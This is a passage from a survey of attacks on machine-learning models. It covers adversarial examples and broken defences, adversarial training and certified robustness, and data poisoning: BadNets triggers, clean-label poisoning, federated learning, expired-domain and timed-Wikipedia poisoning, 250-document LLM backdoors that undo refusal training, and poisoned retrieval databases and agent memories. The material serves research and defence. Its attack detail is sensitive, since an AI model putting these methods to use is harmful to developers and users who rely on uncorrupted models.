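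A physical attack, such as a sticker on a road sign, also has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers usually handle this with expectation over transformation, in which they simulate random changes of viewpoint and lighting, compute the gradient for each and follow the average. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier classified it as the chosen wrong sign in 84.8% of the frames. In *Adversarial Camera Stickers* (2019), Li, Schmidt and Kolter instead put a mostly translucent sticker on the camera lens, which made a classifier mislabel a chosen kind of object.

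These experiments show that the effect also occurs in the physical world. The objection remains that a vandal could simply knock the sign down, although the camera's owner may not notice a sticker on the lens.

### Defences that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, so standard gradient attacks could no longer find adversarial examples even though they still existed. The researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

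Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The encoding changes in jumps, which leaves an attacker no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it is good enough to find an input that fools the classifier.

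| Defence | Idea | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | Replace pixel values with ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuild the image from clean patches, or drop pixels and restore them | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Change the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
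| PixelDefend | Move the image towards a more probable one before classifying it | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training, or training on attacked images, kept accuracy at about 47%, and adding thermometer encoding lowered it. The encoding's inventors had trained their network against a weak attack, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradient: one-step attacks beat iterated ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or an attacker who can change an image without limit still fails on some images. No real defence could produce that last result, because such an attacker can replace the whole image.

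In January 2019 Carlini and many collaborators published detailed guidelines for testing defences. Their checklist, as summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), includes designing adaptive attacks, trying several kinds of attack and verifying that each has run long enough to converge. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose inventors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020.

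Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke every one. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of the general failure rate. But they did not drop any that proved hard to beat, and they used only techniques that other researchers had already published. The inventors of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply to the first message.

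#### Breaking k-Winners-Take-All

One of the thirteen, *k*-Winners-Take-All, was designed to disrupt the gradient. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer passes a list of signals to the next. This defence keeps only the largest signals in a layer, 10% of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals are kept, so the output changes abruptly. Its inventors reported that a network with this feature and adversarial training still classified 50.0% of images correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories.

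Tramèr and colleagues first looked for gaps in the original tests. The inventors had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. They had used transfer attacks as their black-box test and had not tried any attack that queried the defended network directly.

They then ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps. It found some adversarial examples, apparently by luck, while the loss fluctuated without a trend. To see why, they plotted the network's scores along a line leading away from an unaltered image. The plot showed flat steps separated by sudden jumps, even though it covered changes to the image of at most 0.1%. The gradient at any point was accurate only within that point's step, so it was useless for predicting the scores beyond it.

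But the steps still had an overall slope. To find it, the team averaged the slope over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with noise about as large as the attack budget. They changed the image slightly in that direction and repeated the process 100 times. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. On a version without adversarial training, it fell to zero.

#### Why the mistakes continued

Another defence looked for adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the network's scores shifted abnormally. It caught 71.4% of the attacks in its inventors' tests, because standard attacks produce images that the network classifies with either unusually high confidence or an unusually small margin. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another category and altered the attacked image until its scores matched the ordinary image's. Once they had also accounted for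 the added noise, the detector caught none of their attacks.

A third defence used so much randomness that it misclassified an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, found that many new defences still made gradients hard to follow, as in 2018, although their papers argued at length that they did not. He had expected the answer to his title's question to be "undeniably". He blamed the difficulty of the tests, a shortage of expert reviewers at conferences that each received 50 to 100 defence papers, and poor incentives. A researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has a negative result that conferences won't publish. Carlini also thought that reviewers encouraged overclaiming by rejecting modest defences with narrow threat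 models. Researchers who retested defences for language models in 2025 ran into much the same problems.

### A standard test and its limits

In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a standard test that doesn't rely on researchers to attack their own defences properly. It runs four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and one that only queries the model. Its settings are fixed, so a defender can't weaken the test by choosing them badly.

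*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, a set of attacks for testing defences. The leaderboard lists each model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under attack.

Tramèr and colleagues had just argued that nobody can automate an adaptive attack, and the leaderboard partly reflects this limit, with a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For a *k*-Winners-Take-All network, AutoAttack gives a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but running two of its attacks with more restarts lowers this to 7.40%. A 2021 defence based on differential equations drops from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker transfers examples from the model the defence was built on. For most other entries, the two columns are equal or nearly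 equal, which may mean that AutoAttack is accurate for them or that nobody has tried a better attack.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues, conversely, that the standard budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong. Simple detectors spot AutoAttack's images almost perfectly, so the paper concludes that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is weak evidence that detectors work as a defence, because AutoAttack is not designed to evade them. The detector that Tramèr and colleagues beat had also looked effective until someone tried to evade it.

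### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training is one of two approaches that have lasted. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. In the version that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, the developer looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the start of this section. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. They attack the current network on one batch of images, adjust its parameters so that it labels the attacked images correctly, and then repeat the process on the updated network with the next batch. With ten attack steps per batch, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

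It also lowers clean accuracy. This loss is seldom visible in robustness papers, because they rarely report how accurate an undefended model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference for 186 models from the leaderboard. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories of larger photographs.

| Test and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below the best undefended model | Points below a similar undefended network |
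|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much the training itself reduces accuracy, since the best undefended models often have better designs too. But for about half the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the same network and used one for a related network. Among the ten CIFAR-100 models with an exact match, accuracy fell by an average of 14.0 points. Only two of the 186 models beat their undefended counterparts, both by less than half a point.

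The protection is also narrow. Athalye and colleagues noted that a network trained against ℓ∞ changes gains only limited robustness to other kinds of change, so a developer has to guess in advance which kind an attacker will use.

### A guarantee from noise

Randomized smoothing, the other approach that lasted, comes with a proof of robustness, whereas attacks can only prove that a defence fails. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter presented its best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer.

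If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the noisy copies of the shifted image largely overlap with those of the original, so the vote can change only slightly. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, that the leading label wins at least a share p_A of the votes, and that no other label wins more than p_B. Then no change with an ℓ2 norm below R can alter the result:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

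Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5 and "cat" wins 90% of the votes and "dog" 10%, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size, spread evenly, would move every value by about three steps out of 255. Moving every value by eight steps would take an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, well outside the guarantee.

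More noise makes the radius larger but also makes the images harder to classify. The defender also has to estimate the vote from a sample. Cohen and colleagues certified each image using 100,000 noisy copies, with a 0.1% chance of error. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

The theorem holds for any change within the radius, but it does not cover larger changes, some of which people don't notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues, who shifted colours smoothly across a whole image. Such a shift has a large norm but looks natural, and it made certified classifiers return a wrong label with a large certified radius. The certificates were still mathematically valid, because they guaranteed only that nearby images would get the same label, not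 that the label was correct.

Other kinds of proof cover the ℓ∞ norm, but with a large loss of clean accuracy. One network on the leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so in this case the attacks come within 0.4 percentage points of the proven limit.

### Real but fragile features

By 2016 most researchers accepted Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of why adversarial examples exist, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). The explanation assumes that a network behaves almost linearly around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of this assumption. An image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network's output had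 more bends along the path between them than in a random direction. Many small changes to an input can still add up to a large change in a linear model's output, but the success of a one-step attack is not good evidence that deep networks are linear too.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They defined a useful feature as any pattern that helps predict the label. Some useful features, such as the shape of an ear, survive small changes to the image. Others are faint patterns that mean nothing to people but still predict the label on new photographs, and an attacker can reverse these within the budget. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network uses both kinds. If this is right, adversarial training lowers accuracy because it makes the network discard useful information.

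In the main experiment, the researchers slightly altered each image in the CIFAR-10 training set so that a trained network misclassified it, then changed the image's label to match the network's mistake. For example, they altered a picture of a dog so that the network labelled it "cat", then changed its label to "cat". To a human, almost the whole training set was now mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

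The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, the researchers relabelled every category as the next one in a fixed order, so that all dogs were labelled as the same wrong animal. Anything the network learned from the visible dog would now lower its test score, but it still scored 43.7%. The added changes must therefore have carried real information about the categories. This would help explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar fragile features.

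Later that year the online journal *Distill* published several replies. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about real photographs. He concluded that some adversarial examples are just bugs. Gabriel Goh found that the random version of the experiment let some robust information through, which could explain part of its higher score but not the result of the stricter version. Eric Wallace trained networks on images that another network had misclassified without any attack, labelled with its wrong answers, and they too did better than chance. He suggested that the new network in the original experiment was partly copying the old one through its errors. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks thought the result unsurprising because networks readily use any pattern that predicts the label, and they urged researchers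 to study robustness to more than small perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. The narrower claim, that some do, fits the evidence well. Nakkiran's examples refute the title of their paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", but don't explain how a network could learn to recognise real animals from training images whose labels were almost all wrong.

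### The position in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, the top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table was from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An attacker can therefore still make about one in five of its correct answers wrong without moving any colour value by more than eight steps. An undefended network on the same list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The extra column matters for another entry, which would rank first with its AutoAttack score of 75.28% but falls to 73.10% under a more careful attack.

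Madry and colleagues' 2017 model scores 44.04% on the same test, so robustness has improved since then. Much of the improvement came from scale. The training set has 50,000 photographs, and the leading model also used 300 million synthetic ones. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect of adding synthetic images for one type of network. Trained only on real images, the network was 56.9% accurate under PGD. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, that figure rose to 73.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

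In a 2025 conference paper, Wu and colleagues report a larger model with 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. Both figures are higher than those of the leaderboard's best entry, but the leaderboard did not list the model in April 2026, and the robust accuracy was measured only with AutoAttack. Accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. The best CIFAR-100 model listed on RobustBench has 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy.

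Researchers have meanwhile applied these attacks to larger models. A vision-language model converts an image into numbers and processes them together with the user's text. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use PGD to alter the image so that the model is more likely to output a chosen sentence. In *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (2023), Carlini and colleagues used this method to make such models produce text that their training was meant to prevent. Images were easier to attack than text at the time because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts, but gradient searches over text soon became effective too.

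Vision-language-action models output movements for a robot. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), Wang and colleagues placed a small computed patch in the camera's view and cut the success rate on simulated tasks by up to 100%. They tested mainly in simulation and used the model's gradients, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could do the same to a robot in a factory.

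Developers of current multimodal systems can use little of the work on small images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another. It concludes that no existing defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for these systems.

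## Corrupted training data, from laboratory backdoors to poisoned web pages (2019 to 2026)

Poisoning attacks corrupt a model's training data or training updates, whereas the attacks on image classifiers described above leave the model unchanged and look for inputs it gets wrong. For years, most papers assumed that an attacker could put bad examples into the training set and studied only the effects. Later papers examined how an attacker would insert those examples and how many would be needed. For models that learn from web pages, inserting them was easier than researchers had assumed and fewer were needed, but attacking models that learn from data on people's phones looks harder than the early papers claimed.

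### A sticky note on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside company to train an image classifier. The customer accepts the finished model if it is accurate enough on images kept aside for testing. A dishonest trainer therefore wants a model that does well on ordinary images and fails only on images with a secret mark, called the trigger.

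Gu and colleagues first tried this with handwritten digits. The trainer copies randomly chosen training images, adds one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and gives the copies a false label, such as "5" for every 1. The trainer then adds the copies to the training set and trains the network more or less as usual. Every unmarked 1 still has the right label, so the network has to learn to classify a 1 correctly without the pixel and as a 5 with it. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that seemed to respond only to the added pixel.

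They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. The error rate on unmarked images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the marked images did not receive the false label. The customer's test would not reveal the backdoor, because it contains no marked images.

The method also worked on a detector of American road signs. When the trigger was a yellow square the size of a sticky note, the network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. The researchers then stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any mark as the trigger, including one that wouldn't look odd on a road sign, whereas stickers that fool a network without a backdoor need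 a specially computed pattern.

A customer might also download a model and retrain part of it for a new task, which could weaken the backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the final layers of their American network on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived retraining, but it only caused extra errors and no longer produced a label of the attacker's choice. The attacker could strengthen it in advance by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger. Amplifying them by a factor of 20 cut accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful customer might notice.

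### Poison with correct labels

The false labels can expose this attack, because anyone who looks at a picture of a 1 labelled "5" can see that the label is wrong. Some attacks use only correct labels. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) lists several, including Poison Frogs, which has no trigger and targets a single image.

Suppose that an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of a dog, t, as a cat. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a cat, b, and looks for an image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

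‖g(x) − g(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here g(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before its final decision. The first term keeps the poison's g(x) close to that of the dog, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the cat, and β sets the balance between them. The result looks like a cat, so a person checking it will label it "cat". When the developer retrains the final layer with this image, the boundary between the two categories shifts to put the image on the cat side. The dog photograph has almost the same g(x), so it tends to end up on the cat side too. Other dog photographs are hardly affected, so measured overall accuracy would barely change.

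This only works while g stays the same. If the developer trains the whole network from scratch, g changes and may no longer map the two images close together. MetaPoison and an attack by Geiping and colleagues, both in the same survey, handle this case by solving two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a model on the poisoned data, and the outer problem is to adjust the poison until the trained model misclassifies the target.

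### Making a model worse for everyone

Other attackers simply want the model to fail. Take a spam filter that judges words by how often they appear in spam and in ordinary mail. Its training set has 1,000 emails of each kind, and the word "meeting" appears in 100 of the ordinary ones and 10 of the spam. The word is therefore strong evidence that an email is ordinary. An attacker now sends 500 junk emails full of everyday office words, and the users correctly mark them as spam. "Meeting" now appears in 510 of 1,500 spam emails, or 34%, compared with 10% of ordinary mail, and the filter starts to count it as a sign of spam. (The numbers are invented.)

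A developer who tests a mail filter on trusted mail would see the damage from poisoned training data. Gu and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier attack, in which poisoning 10% of the data caused a 99% error rate on the category the attacker chose. The objection is weaker in federated learning, where the developer never sees the training data.

### Federated learning and the 250 million phones

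In each round of federated learning, the server picks n devices and sends them the current model θ. Each returns an update u, the change that its own training made to the model, and the server adds a multiple η of the average update:

θ_new = θ + η · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

An attacker who controls only the data on some devices can poison that data, for example by swapping labels, but the devices still compute their updates correctly. An attacker who has broken into the devices can send any update, an attack researchers call model poisoning. Plain averaging doesn't protect against this. If 49 phones send values near 0.1 and the fiftieth sends 10²⁰, the average is about 2 × 10¹⁸ and the model is useless.

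Several early papers concluded that a single hijacked device could stop plain averaging from ever producing a working model. Others designed attacks for someone who controls up to 25% of the devices, or defences against someone who controls half. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the installations of Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which has about a billion. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost more than $6 billion, and anyone with that much access to other people's phones could make money more directly by stealing bank logins.

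They argued for much lower limits of 0.1% of devices for an attacker who poisons data and 0.01% for one who has to break in. For Gboard, those limits would still be a million and 100,000 phones. They then tested plain averaging at these levels, with stronger attacks than earlier papers had used. CIFAR-10 is the set of small photographs from the previous section, Purchase contains shopping records, and FEMNIST contains handwritten characters.

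| Task | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. That is fair for data poisoning, but a loss of nine or ten points from one device in 10,000 is serious. (Elsewhere in the paper, the FEMNIST losses are about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning, so those figures are uncertain.)

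Plain averaging survived mainly because the server seldom picked a hijacked device. With 50 devices per round, the most used in these tests, and 0.01% of devices hijacked, only about one round in 200 would include a hijacked device. But real systems can use up to 5,000 devices per round, according to the paper, and then about two rounds in five would include one. The researchers also scored each run by the model's highest accuracy. Since one malicious update can permanently ruin the model, that score may partly reflect the model's accuracy before the first such update arrived.

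The evidence for norm-bounding, a simple defence, is much stronger. The server sets a maximum size τ for updates and shrinks any larger update u to that size by multiplying it by τ/‖u‖. This takes almost no computation. At the realistic levels of attack, it kept the loss of accuracy to about one point or less on all three tasks, about as well as methods that need far more computation. When the strongest attack ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices hijacked, the loss was still under five points. A cap on how much data each device may contribute was also enough to stop data poisoning.

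The realistic limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, and two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs such a system. Still, anyone who rejects those limits would have to explain how an attacker could secretly control many millions of phones. A more important restriction is that the paper studied only attacks on overall accuracy. A backdoor changes the answers to a few chosen inputs, so it needs a much smaller change to the model. Researchers disagreed about whether backdoors can succeed in federated learning, as shown by two titles in the references of *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of federated attacks and defences: "Can you really backdoor federated learning?" and "Attack of the tails: Yes, you really can backdoor federated learning".

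### Buying a share of the web

People who train large models on web data have no list of trusted devices to draw on. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that hundreds of papers had studied how poisoned data affects a model, but hardly any had examined how an attacker would get it into the training set. They described two ways to do this, both open to someone with little money or skill.

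The first attack exploits datasets that list the web addresses and captions of images rather than the images themselves. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image under the original caption.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets and priced the expired ones, starting with those that offered the most images per dollar. The shares for sale are lower limits. The last column below is calculated from the others.

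| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |

For $60 a year, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Old datasets are the most exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, someone with $1,000 could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its data, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

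A 0.01% share of LAION-400M is about 41,000 images. To test whether that is enough to corrupt a model, the researchers chose images from the dataset that an attacker could have bought for $1,000, replaced 1,000 of them (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy, and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen photograph the wrong label the researchers had picked. When the aim was to make a filter reject a harmless picture as indecent, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

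The attack also works only if people still download old datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. The only suspicious domain in CC-3M belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements. Their search of LAION-400M was less thorough because they could check only a sample of the many domains with changed images.

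#### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

The second method needs no purchase. Developers often train language models on official full copies of Wikipedia, which the site makes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the site copies an article before they fix it, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently.

An attacker can predict the moment quite well, because the copying programs go through the articles in a fixed order and at much the same speed each time:

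expected time = start of this copy + (time the article was reached last time − start of last copy)

Wikipedia publishes the time each round of copying starts, and the list of edits included in the last copy shows roughly when the programs reached each article. Carlini and colleagues used this information to predict when each article would be copied, and most predictions were right to within about half an hour. Taking into account how quickly editors undo changes, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits and accept that Wikipedia would block an account long before it reached such totals, so the estimate is best read as the chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in the copy.

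Both problems have partial remedies. A dataset can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so that downloaders can discard files that don't match. Six of the datasets now include hashes. But this check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or compress their pictures. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their originals, so a strict check would discard more than half of what remains. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or it could wait a day before finishing a copy and include the corrections made in that time. Waiting a day would remove about four-fifths of the vandalism that a five-minute wait lets through. Neither remedy helps with general crawls of the web, which have no trusted original to compare with and no editors.

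### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. On that view, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those of the two largest sizes, trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a training budget. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

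Every poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

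With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is:

- for the smallest model, 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%
- for the largest model, 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

If the attack had required poisoning the same percentage of the training data as in the smallest model, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data, which would be about 155,000 documents for the largest model.

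Testing three counts of poisoned documents is too few to locate the threshold exactly, and it could still rise slowly with model size between 100 and 250. But the models also picked up the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, which is hard to explain if the percentage of poisoned data matters. This is probably because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the larger amount of clean text.

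The pattern held in other settings. In one, the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at the trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data, although the attack needed more of them when many arrived in the same training step. In another, they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would comply if the request included the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's public service.

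Gibberish is a convenient goal for an experiment because it is easy to measure before a model has learned to follow instructions, but few attackers would want it. Making a model insert a subtle flaw into computer code might take many more documents, and nobody knows yet whether that number would stay constant as models grow. The largest model tested was also small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through the full later training that a commercial developer would use. Still, the experiment undermines the argument that the volume of clean text alone protects a large model. The attack may be feasible for someone who can edit a few hundred pages at the right time.

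### Databases and memories

An attacker can also poison what a model reads after training. Many products search a database for passages related to the user's question and give the best matches to the model along with the question. The attacker writes a passage that resembles the expected question closely enough to rank highly in the search, and includes the false answer that the model should repeat. The attack works as soon as the passage enters the database. Because it does not change the model's parameters, deleting the passage ends the attack, whereas removing a backdoor may require retraining the model.

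A large database gives little protection here, because the model receives only the few passages that the search returns. One bad passage can therefore determine the answer even if millions of others are sound.

The notes that some agents keep between tasks have a similar weakness. If an agent reads a false statement on a web page and saves it, it may rely on that note weeks later in an unrelated task, when the page is gone and nobody can trace the error. If the passage or note contains commands as well as false statements, the attack is also an indirect prompt injection.

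### Finding and removing a backdoor

Some defences filter the training data. Spectral Signatures examines a network's internal representation of each training image and discards outliers, since poisoned images tend to share a trace that other images in their category lack. Other defences look for a trigger in the finished model. Neural Cleanse computes, for each label, the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to any image. The patch normally has to be large, so if a tiny one is enough for one label, the model probably has a backdoor. A developer can also try to remove the backdoor without finding the trigger. Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then retrains the model on clean data to restore its accuracy. The deleted neurons should include the ones that Gu and colleagues saw responding only to their trigger.

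*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. Nearly 60% of the defences act only after training, when the backdoor is already in the model. Only about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, whereas nearly all papers on adversarial-example defences did by early 2020. More than 73% tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on the much harder ImageNet. Most of the attacks they tested against used false labels and visible triggers, and the newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021.

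Abad and colleagues then retested a selection of defences in more than 3,000 experiments. The table shows average results on CIFAR-100 with 1% of the training images poisoned. A good defence has a low attack success rate and high accuracy on clean images.

| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | After training | 73.9% | 82.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | During training | 63.5% | 57.9% |
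| PDB | During training | 36.7% | 64.8% |
| NAD | After training | 33.2% | 64.5% |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 18.1% | 55.2% |
| Metasift | Before training | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| AIBD | After training | 0.1% | 2.9% |

AIBD stops almost every attack, but only by making the model useless, while BadExpert keeps the model accurate but leaves most attacks working. The ranking was completely different on ImageNet. Metasift, one of the worst defences in the results above, was the only one that worked on ImageNet, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. PDB, among the better defences above, failed. Several others reduced accuracy to almost nothing or ran out of time.

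The researchers ran every defence with its default settings, which they admit probably made some look worse than they are. Tuning would help, but a developer who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, or what kind, has little to guide the tuning. The tests also suggest that leaving labels correct helps attackers as much as theory predicts. Detectors that found the BadNets trigger missed Narcissus, an attack that changes no labels.

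These experiments cover only images. For language models, filtering is difficult because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, so the filter has to remove almost all of them. If it catches 90%, an attacker can plant 2,500 documents instead of 250 and still get 250 through. A filter that searches for the unwanted behaviour can also miss poisoned documents that don't contain it. According to Souly and colleagues, Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) got a model to learn chosen responses to particular prompts that appeared nowhere in its training text.

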